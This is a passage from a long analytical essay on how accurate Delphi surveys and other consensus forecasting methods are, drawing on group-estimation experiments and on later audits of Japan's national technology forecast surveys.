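These studies differ in what people saw, how they could respond and how the researchers scored the group. Becker, Almaatouq and Horvát (2020), in *Network Structures of Collective Intelligence*, tried to explain the conflict by testing two kinds of communication. They recruited 4,000 people online and put them into 200 groups of 20. In half the groups, members saw only each other's numbers, as in a simple Delphi survey, and gave five estimates. In the other half, members talked in a chatroom for three minutes. Exchanging numbers improved the group's mean in 45% of groups and chatting improved it in 54%, but neither figure differs clearly from the 50% expected by chance.

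Becker, Almaatouq and Horvát found that discussion improved 69% of estimates when more than half the group had first answered on the same side of the group's mean as the truth, but only 40% when less than half had. They argue that a few people have most of the influence in a discussion, and that these people are almost as likely to be badly informed as well informed. The most talkative people did sway their groups, but talkativeness had almost no correlation with accuracy. If influence falls on people more or less at random, the group moves towards the truth only when most of its members start on the right side of the mean.

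The three-person panel in the previous section shows how this could affect forecast dates. Its members predicted 2020, 2022 and 2027, with a mean of 2023, and the technology arrived in 2030. Only one prediction was later than the mean. A few very late answers often leave most of the panel earlier than the mean. If the technology then arrives even later, that majority is on the wrong side, and an open discussion is more likely to make the mean worse than better.

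Exchanging numbers was less sensitive to the starting point, but the result still depended on who was more stubborn. In the new experiment, groups improved when the accurate members stuck to their estimates and got worse when the inaccurate ones did. Accurate members had been more stubborn in the 2017 networks, but evidently that can't be relied on.

Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, reached a similar conclusion by reanalysing four earlier experiments with 2,885 participants. When the first answers had a long tail of extreme values, groups did better if influence was concentrated in a few people. When the answers were more symmetrical, groups did better if influence was evenly spread. A few extreme guesses can distort an average, and giving extra weight to one person reduces the distortion because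 that person is unlikely to have made one of those guesses. Extreme guesses affect the median less, so a survey that publishes the median would gain less from giving anyone extra influence.

### Reasons and working the answer out together

In one of Dalkey's experiments, students whose second answers fell outside the middle half of the group's answers had to write down their reasons, which the whole group read before answering a third time. Their final medians were no more accurate than those of a control group that saw only statistics. In another experiment where participants were given reasons, the answers were most accurate in the second round and got worse afterwards. These results count against the idea that reading reasons should help more than seeing a median if some panellists know about obstacles that others have missed.

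Dalkey suspected that the students' lack of hard information was the problem, since feeding back their reasons amounted to "piling opinion on opinion". A student guessing the number of telephones in Africa has little to share beyond the guess, whereas an engineer may know of a real obstacle.

A later experiment by Rowe and Wright, published in 1996 as *The Impact of Task Characteristics on the Performance of Structured Group Forecasting Techniques*, gave some support to sharing reasons. People who read each other's reasons were less inclined to change their forecasts than people who saw statistics or no feedback, but when they did change them, the new forecasts tended to be better. In a good round, people should change their forecasts because of an argument and not because of the median. A survey with written reasons may therefore converge less, and an organiser who stops only when the panel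 agrees could mistake this for failure.

The clearest recent evidence comes from Barrera-Lemarchand, Lescano-Charreau and colleagues (2025), in *Collective problem decomposition drives the wisdom of deliberative crowds*. They first repeated the Buenos Aires experiment online with 500 people in chatrooms of four, giving groups five minutes per question instead of one. This time even single groups did better than the average of their members' first answers, with a typical error of 0.72 against 1.18 on a standardised scale. In the chat logs, groups reached agreement in two main ways. Some shared their initial numbers and settled on one in between, while others set those numbers aside and broke the problem into parts. To estimate the number of steps inside the Buenos Aires Obelisk, for instance, a group might compare it to a 20-storey building and multiply 20 by the number of steps per floor.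 The groups that broke problems down tended to be more accurate, although their members had not been more accurate to begin with.

To test whether the method caused the improvement, the researchers randomly assigned 60 new groups to one approach or the other. Groups told to break the problem down had smaller errors than groups told to share and combine their numbers. The effect was modest (0.26 standard deviations) and only just statistically significant. In a third experiment, with 160 people, those who broke problems down in a group improved more than those who did it alone.

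A conventional Delphi survey is closer to the less successful approach, because it collects finished estimates and reports how they are distributed. An organiser could instead ask the panel to agree on the steps a technology has to go through, such as testing, approval and fleet production, and then estimate each one. This would suit deployment dates, because different specialists know about different steps, but the forecast could still be wrong if the whole panel leaves out the same step.

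Reading other panellists' reasons also takes time, and each new panellist adds more to read. *Delphi with feedback of rationales*, by Belton, Wright and colleagues (2021), examines how large a group can be before its members become overloaded, demotivated or disengaged. This limit matters most for national surveys with hundreds or thousands of respondents, where nobody could read everyone's comments and the organisers have to select or summarise them.

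### From almanac facts to real forecasts

Nearly all these questions had answers that somebody already knew. Members of a group may each know something relevant about Africa's telephones, and their errors may partly cancel out. With a technology twenty years away, the decisive facts may not exist yet, so members have much less relevant knowledge to share through feedback. Dalkey acknowledged that neither the subject matter nor the students closely matched the intended use. For example, students were most accurate with about 30 seconds per question, but he warned against applying that finding to forecasts of technological events.

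The experiments also removed many of the pressures on a real panel. Lorenz and colleagues paid for accuracy in a way that gave nobody a reason to mislead the others, and they excluded competition, authority and group pressure. Becker, Almaatouq and Horvát used anonymous strangers, and suggest that status and group norms may have stronger effects in organisations. A car executive on a roadmap panel has a stake in the date, will meet the other members again, and may have retired before anyone can score the forecast. Laboratory results can show that people with every reason to be accurate may still converge without improving, but not how often this happens when some panellists would gain from being wrong.

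Forecasting tournaments come closer, because nobody knows the answers when people make their forecasts. The Good Judgment Project, led by Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, competed from 2011 in a geopolitical forecasting tournament run by a US intelligence research agency. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers and colleagues, 2014) describes its first two years. The project randomly assigned some volunteers to work alone and others to online teams, where they could share information and debate their reasons before each gave their own probability. Team members had better Brier scores than people working alone. Their probabilities matched the frequency of events more closely, and they were better at distinguishing events that would happen from those that would not.

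The comparison tested much more than an extra round. Team members could exchange news and arguments for months and update their forecasts whenever they liked, and they regularly saw their scores. Most Delphi panellists get one summary and never see a score. *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds* (Atanasov et al., 2017) compared the project's forecasting polls with prediction markets, using more than 2,400 participants and 261 events. The simple mean of the polls was less accurate than the market price. The team polls beat the markets only after the researchers gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people with good track records, and corrected the probabilities for systematic error. A panel forecasting for 2045 does not have such track records to use.

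The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) borrows from Delphi but allows open discussion. Each expert looks into the question and gives a private first estimate, usually with a lowest and highest plausible value and a level of confidence. The group then compares estimates and discusses the differences. Everyone gives a second private estimate, and the organisers average these, so the group never has to agree.

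Hemming and colleagues (2018) tested the protocol in *Eliciting Improved Quantitative Judgements Using the IDEA Protocol*. They randomly divided 76 people with varying expertise into eight groups, which estimated 14 future quantities and events on Australia's Great Barrier Reef. The groups' averages were almost always more accurate than the individuals' estimates, and both improved after discussion. Part of the improvement came from clearing up ambiguous wording, which Gordon and Helmer had also noticed in 1964. A second round does provide this benefit, but organisers could get much of it by testing their questions beforehand. All the groups followed the protocol, so the study can't separate the effect of discussion from that of having more time to think.

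These tests asked about outcomes that were really uncertain, and the people who made forecasts about the Great Barrier Reef had relevant expertise. But most of the outcomes were known within about a year, and forecasters could often start from current conditions and adjust a little. They have much less to start from when forecasting how long a new technology will take to reach a tenth of the market.

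### How detailed stories change judged probability

Scenarios can also mislead a consensus exercise, because a detailed story can seem more likely than the event it contains. Suppose a scenario for 2035 has a carmaker solving night driving, a regulator approving the system and robotaxis then spreading to every large city. This can't be more probable than robotaxis reaching those cities by any route, because each added detail either lowers the probability or leaves it the same.

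Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, found that professional forecasters, many of whom had used scenarios in their own work, rated two events together as more probable than one of them alone. At a forecasting conference in 1982, they asked one group for the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. They asked another group for the probability of both a Russian invasion of Poland and a complete suspension of relations that year. The typical estimate was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for both events. The invasion gave people a reason for the suspension, which made the suspension easier to believe.

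Merely imagining an event can have a similar effect. For *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event* (1978), Carroll asked people before the 1976 US presidential election to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. People who had imagined a Carter victory were more likely to expect one, although they had learnt nothing new about the election. A workshop that spends a day describing one future in detail may likewise make its members think that future more likely without giving them any evidence for it.

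Writing several competing scenarios does not necessarily solve this. In *Expert Political Judgment*, Tetlock (2005) tested the idea with experts on Canada and Japan. The experts judged the probabilities of a set of outcomes that covered every possibility and did not overlap, so the probabilities should have added up to one. After imagining in detail how various outcomes might come about, they rated many of the outcomes as more likely than before, and the probabilities added up to more than one. In a hypothetical example, a panel on driverless cars might give 40% to rapid spread, 45% to slow spread and 50% to no spread beyond a few cities. These figures total 135%, so at least one of them is too high.

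The effect was stronger among the experts Tetlock calls "foxes", who draw on many ideas, than among "hedgehogs", who rely on one big one. Foxes had generally been the better forecasters, but their openness to new possibilities made it easier for them to find each story plausible. A panel chosen for its open-mindedness could therefore be more vulnerable to this error. Organisers can reduce it by asking for all the probabilities on one page and requiring them to total 100%, though the individual probabilities may still be wrong.

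Scenarios can also reduce overconfidence. Schoemaker (1993), in *Multiple Scenario Development*, found that business students gave wider ranges for uncertain quantities after working through several scenarios. This is often an improvement, because people's ranges are usually too narrow. The result is compatible with Tetlock's because the two exercises asked for different things. Someone who has imagined a fast and a slow future will extend a range in both directions. If asked about each future separately, the same person may rate both as more likely, and both increases can't be right if the probabilities already added up to 100%.

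The Good Judgment Project found a way to use scenarios without this side effect. In its first year, it taught some volunteers to imagine more possibilities but also warned them not to overpredict change or let their probabilities add up to more than 100%. These volunteers forecast more accurately than those without training, though training in probability worked better still. Wright, O'Brien and colleagues (2020), in *Scenario Planning and Foresight*, describe a similar tension in organisations, where scenario methods can challenge business as usual but also narrow what managers expect.

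If a panel's dates are too early, the content of its scenarios probably matters more than their number. Imagining how approval could stall or costs could stay high should push the dates later, while three detailed success stories could push them earlier. The experiments on judged probability didn't test this with deployment dates, but they do provide a check that works at any horizon. If the probabilities of mutually exclusive outcomes add up to 135%, they are wrong whatever happens, and an organiser can correct them the same day instead of waiting until 2050.

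## National technology surveys checked decades later

Japan has the longest record of consensus forecasts that anyone can check against events. About every five years since 1971, its government has surveyed experts about when they expect future technologies to arrive. Unlike the students who guessed about telephones in Africa, these experts worked in science and technology, and the government wanted their answers to help plan research.

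The National Institute of Science and Technology Policy (NISTEP) has run the exercise since the fifth survey, in 1992. Expert committees write hundreds of topics, each a short statement such as "Development of an HIV vaccine". In a two-round Delphi survey, panellists then rate each topic's importance and estimate when it will happen. For the twelfth survey, NISTEP's call for participants (2024) listed about 836 topics covering the period to 2055.

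### The 70% realization rate

In *Have Past Foresight exercises been able to correctly indicate future directions?*, Yokoo (2011) reported an audit of the five surveys published between 1971 and 1992. Twelve panels of experts judged whether each topic had come about fully, partly or not at all by late 2009. About 70% had come about at least in part. The share that had not come about did not shrink much as the years passed, because some topics were too hard to achieve within decades and others were no longer worth pursuing.

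Yokoo did not compare the forecast years with the actual years, because it is often hard to say exactly when a technology arrived. The 1971 panel, for example, expected a worldwide real-time booking system for transport and hotels by 1980. Kishimoto, Yokoo and Tomizawa (2015), in a Japanese paper on realized forecasts and science policy, note that auditors judged this topic realized by 1992. The topic would have received the same mark whether the system had arrived in 1980 or in 1992.

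Topics in health, life science, safety and the environment had high realization rates, while transport and energy had low ones. An earlier audit, in NISTEP's *The Sixth Technology Forecast Survey* (1997), found that only 5 of the 20 transport topics from 1971 and 8 of the 20 from 1977 had been even partly realized by 1996. In energy, the figures were 6 of 24 and 5 of 21.

Technical problems were the most common reason for failure, but cost mattered more in transport than in most fields. Cost stopped a planned network of large hovercraft and hydrofoils, for instance. In communications, about 30% of the unrealized topics in the 1987 and 1992 surveys failed because a different technology met the need first. For those topics, the panels may have predicted the need correctly but named the wrong technology.

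### Full and partial realization

The 70% figure combines fully realized and partly realized topics. The Institute for Future Engineering (未来工学研究所) separated the two in its *Study about the realization rate of the Delphi survey*, using assessments made about twenty years after each survey. The share of topics fully realized fell with each successive survey, from 28% to 10%.

| Survey | Topics | Fully realized | Partly realized | Not realized | Topics with near dates |
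|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1971 | 644 | 28% | 36% | 36% | 24% |
| 1977 | 656 | 21% | 42% | 37% | 32% |
| 1982 | 800 | 20% | 51% | 29% | 27% |
| 1987 | 1,071 | 16% | 55% | 29% | 13% |
| 1992 | 1,149 | 10% | 58% | 32% | 2% |

NISTEP counted 114 of the 549 topics assessed from the 1977 survey as fully realized (21%), 232 as partly realized (42%) and 203 as unrealized (37%). Its chart has 63% partly realized and 16% unrealized, which is probably a mistake. The chart seems to show the combined share of fully and partly realized topics as the partly realized share, which leaves too little for the unrealized topics.

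The falling share of full successes doesn't prove that the experts got worse. The later surveys had far fewer topics with near dates (last column), so more of the 1992 list had little or no time between the forecast date and the audit. Topics in the later surveys were also more often about widespread use and less often about developing a technology. The Institute for Future Engineering points out that widespread use depends on social conditions and is hard to judge, so auditors often chose "partly realized".

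NISTEP counted a topic as partly realized when one part had happened and another had not, when only some of a requirement had been met, or when an undefined expression left the topic's realization open to interpretation. In the 1971 survey, the auditors assessed 12 topics on developing the medical care system and found three fully realized and nine partly realized. The panel's success rate was therefore 100% if partly realized topics count and 25% if they don't. For nine topics on explaining the processes of life, the corresponding rates were 100% and 11%.

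*Survey on the status of realization of future science and technology* (2022), by the Institute for Future Engineering, examined 1,596 topics from the surveys of 1992, 1997 and 2001 and again arrived at a figure of about 70%. The institute's staff first looked for evidence such as press releases and news reports, then asked NISTEP's network of experts about unclear cases. Specialists made the final decisions. The verdicts are therefore better documented than they would be from panel discussion alone.

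The new figure does not update the score for all three surveys, because the institute re-examined only those 1992 topics that the previous audit had judged unrealized. Of these, 147 did not appear in the later surveys. Including old failures should have lowered the rate if they were still unrealized. But the total again counts partial realization, so the agreement between the two audits is weak evidence of whether the forecast dates were accurate.

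### What the audits suggest about the dates

NISTEP grouped the 1971 and 1977 topics by forecast year, which allows a rough check of whether they arrived on time. Its percentages imply that, in both surveys, about 29% of the topics forecast for 1990 or earlier had been fully realized by 1996. If the median dates had been unbiased, about half of these topics should have been realized on time, and more than half by 1996. By the strict standard of full realization, the panels' dates were much too early.

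If partly realized forecasts also count, the same groups reach about 68% and 72%, which an unbiased panel could easily have produced. Any conclusion about the dates therefore depends on whether a forecast of "practical use" or "widespread use" counts as correct when only part of it happens. Someone planning a road or a factory will usually need the whole forecast to come true.

The 1992 survey looks no better. According to NISTEP's summary, *The 5th Technology Forecast Survey*, the panel expected about 80% of its topics to happen between 2001 and 2010. By late 2009, only 10% had happened in full, although most had been forecast to happen by then, even allowing for topics dated 2010 or later.

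The panellists' doubts were more informative than many of their dates. For each of 72 topics in the 1971 survey, at least 30% of respondents said the topic would never be realized. By 1996, 3% of those topics had been fully realized and 19% at least partly, compared with 23% and 58% of all topics in the survey. A median date can hide these doubts, so it helps to publish the share of "never" answers next to it.

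Forecast dates also moved later from one survey to the next. NISTEP compared 382 forecasts for topics that appeared with the same content in 1992 and 1997. Their average date moved from late 2006 to early 2013, a delay of 6.3 years, so the experts thought these topics were further away on average in 1997 than in 1992. Of these topics, 342 moved at least three years later, and only two moved at least three years earlier. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the panels, because topics that had succeeded in the meantime were less likely to be asked about again.

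The clearest case is preventing metastasis, the spread of cancer from one organ to others. In some surveys, both medical and life-science panellists answered questions about it, which produced two dates.

| Survey | Forecast for preventing metastasis | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 1977 | 1993 | 16 |
| 1982 | 1999 and 2003 | 17 and 21 |
| 1987 | 2002 and 2005 | 15 and 18 |
| 1992 | 2007 and 2011 | 15 and 19 |
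| 1997 | 2013 | 16 |

In the ninth survey, in 2009, the question was about a drug instead, and the experts predicted that it would be developed in 2023 and in general use in 2032. Over more than thirty years, the predicted date for reaching the goal stayed about as far in the future. The experts evidently revised their dates as each deadline approached but did not learn from the earlier delays that this kind of problem takes longer than they expect.

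The 1971 panel forecast that a technique for producing identical laboratory animals from body cells would exist by 2000. In the 1997 survey, the panel forecast that cloning livestock from body cells would be in practical use in 2015. In February 1997, shortly after the panellists had answered, scientists announced the birth of Dolly, a sheep cloned from a body cell.

A first success in a laboratory is not practical use, so this should not be scored as eighteen years early. The 1971 forecast concerned something closer to what the scientists achieved, and it was only about three years too late. In the Japanese original of the article (2010), Yokoo suggests reading the forecast of 2000 loosely, as a sign that about half the experts thought cloning possible in the long run. The later panel's more serious failure was not realizing how close the breakthrough was. A median leaves out a far-sighted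 minority, which Yokoo considers a general weakness of Delphi surveys.

In each survey, 20% to 30% of the topics forecast for after the twenty-year audit had already been at least partly realized by then. Auditors identified 13 topics from the 1992 survey that had arrived more than five years early, nine of them in life science or health, but classed all 13 as only partly realized. One was space tourism around the Earth, forecast for 2016, and another was an explanation of the link between thought and the activity of neurons, forecast for 2018. A stricter auditor would probably not have counted some of these as early, because they were unfinished.

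### Stakes and optimism in Britain and Austria

Experts who answer a national survey may gain or lose from its results. Britain's Technology Foresight Programme, launched in 1994, included a Delphi survey and aimed to link public science spending more closely to wealth creation, according to POST, the British Parliament's research office. A researcher who hoped for funding therefore had a reason to describe a technology as important and achievable soon, even if they thought it was thirty years away.

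This kind of strategic answer is hard to detect, because an honest enthusiast may give the same date. The organisers can also introduce errors. The Royal Society complained in 1995 that tight timetables and too little secretarial support had pushed the British panels to draw conclusions before anyone had fully analysed the data. *Review and Analysis of National Foresight* (2003), from the Institute for Technology Assessment and Systems Analysis in Karlsruhe (ITAS), reports that Britain's next foresight programme left out the Delphi survey.

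Austria's survey ran from 1996 to 1998 and usually looked 15 years ahead. According to ITAS, its stated aim was to find areas of research in which the country was strong and had a promising future, so its experts, too, may have had a stake in the prospects they were judging. Tichy found that experts in business who rated themselves highest were especially optimistic about whether an innovation would be realized, how new it was, and whether their country could lead in exploiting it commercially. People with money or a reputation at stake would probably answer that way, but so might people who had seen real progress inside their own firms.

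The optimism was also greater for the least pioneering innovations and for organisational ones. This suggests that experts may be just as likely to be too hopeful about an innovation that already works but still needs customers, training or new rules as about a distant scientific goal. A short-term forecast is therefore not necessarily reliable.

These results compare experts with each other, not with events, so the specialists' dates could still be more accurate. Tichy considers self-rating a suitable way to find specialists, but recommends mixing them with people who have other kinds of knowledge and other employers. A large Delphi survey can do this more easily than a small committee.

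### Comparisons of methods and sources

The national audits don't show whether a different method would have produced more accurate dates. *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye et al., 2013) compared forecasts made by different methods and tested whether nine attributes affected accuracy. Only two had a statistically significant effect. Forecasts were more accurate when they used quantitative rather than qualitative methods, and when they had shorter horizons.

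A forecast counted as successful if the event happened within 30% of the forecast's horizon on either side of the forecast year. A forecast made in 2015 for 2025 would pass if the event happened between 2022 and 2028, so the driverless shuttle in the opening section would just qualify. By this rule, 38% to 39% of forecasts up to ten years ahead succeeded, compared with 14% of longer ones, even though the longer forecasts had more years of leeway.

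Expert forecasts included the most events that eventually happened, while quantitative methods were best at predicting when. This fits the Japanese record, where panels named many developments that came about in some form but were much less reliable about the year. Analysts can extrapolate a trend only when they have past data, as they do for computer speeds or battery prices but did not for cloned sheep in 1996. Technologies with such data may also be easier to date by any method, so these results don't show that a government should replace its experts with trend lines.

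Fye and colleagues also found that forecasts were as likely to put an event too late as too early, which is hard to reconcile with the strict reading of the Japanese surveys. The difference may come from the mix of methods and time horizons, or from how each study treated events that had not happened yet. Leaving those out makes events that happen later than forecast look less common.

Kott and Perconti (2018) reached a far more favourable result in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*. They took 81 forecasts of ground warfare technology, nearly all aimed at 2020, from five sources of the 1990s. Ten senior US Army scientists scored the forecasts from 0 ("not true at all") to 1 ("entirely true"), and the average was 0.76. Forecasts about sensing, communication and computing averaged 0.87, while those about weapons, vehicles and protection averaged 0.65.

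The sources had little to do with consensus, so this result is not evidence that consensus works. They included a news magazine article, a think-tank report, a book by a single analyst and a military adventure novel. If anything, the result shows that individual writers can score well without any consensus rounds. The pooled list also contained opposite claims. For example, one said that an aerial gunship would carry an electromagnetic gun and another said that no such gun would be available on any air or ground platform, so one of the two was likely to be right.

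The test was also fairly easy to pass. A technology counted if a qualified prototype existed, someone offered it for sale, or any technologically developed country had it in service, even experimentally. No army had to adopt it widely. Kott and Perconti had good reasons for this choice, since armies may not buy a weapon until they need it, and the researchers wanted to separate technical progress from politics. They were therefore mostly scoring technical capability or first commercial availability. The forecasts might look much worse if a technology had to be in a tenth of the vehicles in service to count.

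In 1981, a Delphi panel considered 18 possible developments in mental health care and expected nine to happen and nine not to. Thirty years later, researchers judged 13 of the 18 predictions (72%) correct. Someone tossing a coin would do at least that well about 5% of the time. The panel probably had some foresight, but 18 cases are few, and the score measures only whether something happened, not when.

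### How judging rules change the score

The same forecasts can yield very different scores, as the audits themselves show.

| Forecasts | A generous rule | A stricter rule |
|---|---|---|
| Japan's 1992 survey | 68% fully or partly realized | 10% fully realized |
| Japan's 1971 topics on medical care systems | 100% fully or partly realized | 25% fully realized |
| Japan's 1977 topics on space | 94% of assessed topics at least partly realized | 25% of all topics fully realized |
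| Military forecasts for 2020 | 89% judged promising research directions | 73% scored above one half |

Partial credit accounts for most of the gap in the Japanese figures. If each partly realized topic from 1992 counted as half a success, the survey would score 39%, but a treatment that works for most patients would then earn the same half point as one that works for a few. Kott and Perconti let their judges choose from several levels of credit, which is more precise, although two judges may still disagree about what "mostly true" means.

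Their judges sometimes disagreed. Scores ranged from 0 to 1 on whether a tank, gun or mortar would operate unmanned. Kott and Perconti chose the prevailing view instead of averaging the scores, and gave extra weight to published evidence and to the judges with the most relevant knowledge. This may produce a better verdict, but it gives Kott and Perconti some influence over the final figure. It would help to publish the range of scores as well, as a Delphi survey does for its forecasts.

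Vague wording can raise a score in more than one way. In the Japanese audit, a topic with an undefined expression could be classed as partly realized, which made it difficult for the topic to fail. Kott and Perconti dropped statements that were too vague to judge, which also kept them from failing. They also removed qualifiers, so a claim that a technology was possible if research went well became a claim that it would be available by 2020. This makes scoring simpler, but it holds the writers to more confidence than they expressed.

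The results also depend on which topics are assessed. In its 1996 audit, NISTEP assessed every topic forecast for 1996 or earlier, but included later ones only if they had already been at least partly realized. It therefore counted early successes but left out distant topics with no result yet. This made little difference for the surveys as a whole, since the topics forecast for 1995 or earlier had almost the same combined rate as the assessed list. It could matter more in a small field. The auditors assessed 18 of the 32 space topics from 1977 and found 17 at least partly realized, which is 94% of the assessed topics but 53% of the original list, some of which was not yet due.

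Checking whether experts' topics came true also can't show which technologies they failed to ask about. Kishimoto and Tomizawa (2025), in a Japanese paper on AI in the Delphi surveys, searched the topics for "AI" and "artificial intelligence". They found 14 matching topics in the 1992 survey, none in the ninth survey and 44 in the twelfth. The ninth survey came just as a new wave of interest in AI was beginning. Some of its topics may have described AI in other words, but any omission won't lower its realization rate, which covers only the topics included. Kott and Perconti acknowledge the same limitation in their own study and consider a missed technology as serious as a false forecast.

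By their last and most generous measure, they counted 72 of the 81 forecasts as correct because research had advanced and was still active, even where nobody had built the system. A research manager might find that useful, since money spent on a promising field may not be wasted. But it is a poor test of whether the forecast dates were accurate, because a field such as cancer metastasis can remain active for a century while its goal stays twenty years away, and the forecast would count as correct at every check.

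### When a forecast guides funding

Japan's surveys are meant to influence research. NISTEP's outline of the twelfth survey (2024) describes the results as evidence for national science plans and a reference for funding bodies when they set research goals. If a panel says a technology is important and achievable by 2035, and a ministry then funds it, the forecast may help make itself come true. Gordon and Helmer's self-consistent forecast, described earlier, would account for this by predicting what will happen after the forecast is published. A survey median reflects this effect only if the panellists considered it when they answered.

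Among the topics in Japan's 1971 survey, 78% of those with an importance score above 90 had been at least partly realized by 1996, compared with 32% of those scoring below 40. The gap was much smaller for full realization, at 24% compared with 16%. Important topics probably attracted more funding, which may explain some of the difference, but they also met stronger demand from patients, companies and the public. They might have succeeded just as often if the survey had not been published.

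NISTEP attributed some of the success in space to national programmes, which gave the government control over both the money and the goals. Energy was also a political priority at the time of the 1977 survey, soon after the oil crisis, and many of the energy topics concerned replacements for oil. Then oil prices settled, the alternatives looked expensive, and most of the energy topics failed. A government may start a programme because of a forecast, but the resulting product can still become uncompetitive. For a technology that depends on private buyers, such as a car, the energy topics are probably a better guide than the space topics.

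The history of online services is also evidence against a strong influence. Panels in several surveys from 1971 onwards anticipated booking, shopping and looking up information over networks. Kishimoto and colleagues searched a database of major Japanese science policies for signs that the government had acted on these ideas. Information and electronics became an explicit policy area only in the early 1980s, and policies first mentioned the internet in the late 1990s, after commercial services had begun in Japan in 1992. Government laboratories had worked on computers earlier, so public money may have helped indirectly, but the services the panels foresaw seem to have come mostly from elsewhere.

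A single country can fund only part of the world's research. POST put Britain's share at about 5% in the 1990s. A national forecast therefore has little influence on when a technology is first made to work anywhere in the world. It has more influence on deployment at home, where the same government may approve products, build infrastructure and act as a customer. To measure this influence, auditors could compare similar topics that did and did not receive money after a survey, preferably in several countries.

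Yokoo warns that it would be dangerous to feel reassured when a panel says a technology is a long way off, because many life science technologies have arrived earlier than forecast. A ministry that trusts such a forecast may postpone its research and then find that another country has developed the technology first. The forecast can also be self-fulfilling at home if everyone who might have developed the technology decides to wait.

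The surveys may have attracted funding that helped some technologies succeed, so a high realization rate is weaker evidence of foresight. That possibility doesn't excuse dates that were too early. If the funding sped up the work, the technologies would have arrived even later without it, and the panels' dates would have been further off.

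## First-round and second-round answers compared in real surveys

To find out whether a survey's last round made its dates better or worse, researchers have to score the answers from both rounds against the same events, because the published dates alone can't show this. In *Evaluating Delphi survey accuracy in transportation*, Niyazov, Maibakh and colleagues (2026) examined 167 transport topics, ranging from high-speed rail to autonomous vehicles, from Japan's surveys of 1992, 1997 and 2001. They had 647 observations.

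In the first round, 26.4% of the transport forecasts were accurate, compared with 23.4% in the second, according to *HSE Experts Reveal Low Accuracy of Technology Forecasts in Transportation*, the Russian university HSE's own account of the study. Aviation and rail had the lowest rates. Transport was also one of the weakest fields in the earlier Japanese audits, so Delphi surveys in general are probably more accurate than this.

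Olesia Maibakh, one of the researchers, argues that the fall calls into question the assumption that repeating a survey automatically makes it more accurate. That is fair, but a fall of three percentage points in a sample this size is not enough to support the much stronger claim that the second round made the answers worse.

### Testing the three-point fall

If the 647 observations were independent and split evenly between the two rounds, the standard error of the difference in accuracy would be 3.4 percentage points, which is larger than the fall itself. The formula is √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)], where p is the overall accuracy and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of observations in each round. The 95% confidence interval would run from a fall of about 10 points to a rise of about 4, so the second round may have reduced accuracy, left it unchanged or raised it slightly.

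The observations aren't independent, though, because both rounds covered the same topics. A forecast that was right in both rounds, or wrong in both, doesn't show which round was better. McNemar's test, the usual one for paired yes-or-no results, therefore uses only the forecasts that were right in one round and wrong in the other.

With an even split, the second round had about ten fewer accurate forecasts than the first. The probability of a gap at least that large arising by chance depends on how many forecasts changed in each direction. If ten went from right to wrong and none from wrong to right, it is about 1 in 500. If 25 got worse and 15 got better, it is about 15%. HSE University gives neither count and reports no significance test.

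Each topic also supplied nearly four observations on average, presumably about two per round, and observations on the same topic will tend to succeed or fail together. The ten lost hits could therefore come from as few as five topics. Even if all five changed in the same direction, that would happen by chance about 6% of the time.

The result is better evidence against a large benefit than against a small one. If feedback had raised accuracy from 26% to 35%, for example, a study of this size would probably have shown some improvement.

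The comparison also depends on what counts as an accurate forecast, which HSE University does not define. It treats 25% accuracy as meaning that three in four forecasts did not come true. But if both rounds covered the same topics, its rule must depend partly on the forecast date, because whether a technology has arrived by now is the same for both rounds.

### Technologies between the laboratory and the market

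Forecasts were least accurate for technologies in the middle stages of maturity, when a technology is first entering practical use or going through its first improvements. Panels did much better with technologies that were still in research and development or already spreading. The researchers call this drop in accuracy a "forecastability pit".

Alexey Sukharev, another of the researchers, suggests that technologies at this stage often fail for economic reasons even though they work. It is also hard to tell which of several similar solutions will win, as with battery and hydrogen cars. Japan's communications panels had this problem when they correctly predicted a need but named the wrong technology.

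Forecasts of widespread use were not the worst here, though they should have been if deployment dates are too early because many conditions have to be met together. This may be because a technology that is already spreading has met several of those conditions and has sales figures that experts can extrapolate. A technology at the prototype stage has neither advantage, although a working prototype may make people feel that a date is now easy to give.

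### How answers changed in Japan's tenth survey

NISTEP based the main analysis of its tenth survey, in 2014, on the first round because it wanted to keep unusual opinions that might turn out to be far-sighted. A survey held a few months before the discovery of high-temperature superconductors in 1986 had included a comment suggesting that they might come early, but the combined result did not reflect it.

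NISTEP still ran a second round, and *The 10th Science and Technology Foresight* (Yokoo and Koshiba, 2016) analysed what it changed. The survey covered 932 topics. In September 2014, 4,309 experts answered, and 1,933 of them took part again in October. Experts estimated when each technology would work somewhere in the world and when it would come into use in Japanese society. The question about use combined two stages of deployment, first availability and wider spread.

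More than half the panel had left by the second round, so a change in the results could reflect who stayed. Yokoo and Koshiba therefore compared the rounds twice, once with everyone who answered and once with only the people who took part in both rounds. They counted a date as changed if it moved by more than a year.

| Share of topics where, in the second round, | Technology works: everyone | Technology works: both rounds only | In use: everyone | In use: both rounds only |
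|---|---|---|---|---|
| the median moved later | 22% | 16% | 25% | 17% |
| the median moved earlier | 6% | 8% | 6% | 10% |
| the middle half of the answers narrowed | 41% | 38% | 57% | 48% |
| the middle half of the answers widened | 9% | 6% | 9% | 9% |

Most of the narrowing remains when the comparison is limited to people who took part in both rounds, so it came mainly from experts changing their answers. The shift towards later dates shrinks by at least half. For technical dates, the share of topics that moved later exceeded the share that moved earlier by 16 percentage points among all participants, but by only 8 among those who took part in both rounds. For dates of use, the same restriction reduces the difference from 19 points to 7. Much of the shift therefore came from people leaving after the first round, because they had tended to give earlier dates than those who stayed.

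Experts left 85% of technical dates and 82% of dates of use unchanged, and about seven in ten of the changes were towards the most common answer. Many of these changes ended on a round number. On the technical question, 259 of the 702 answers that moved later from 2020 moved to exactly 2025, as did 186 of the 304 that moved earlier from 2030. On many topics, the middle half of the answers ended up spanning exactly five years. Because 2025 was also the most common forecast, these figures can't separate the influence of the group from a preference for round numbers. Either way, the experts would not have learnt much about the particular technology.

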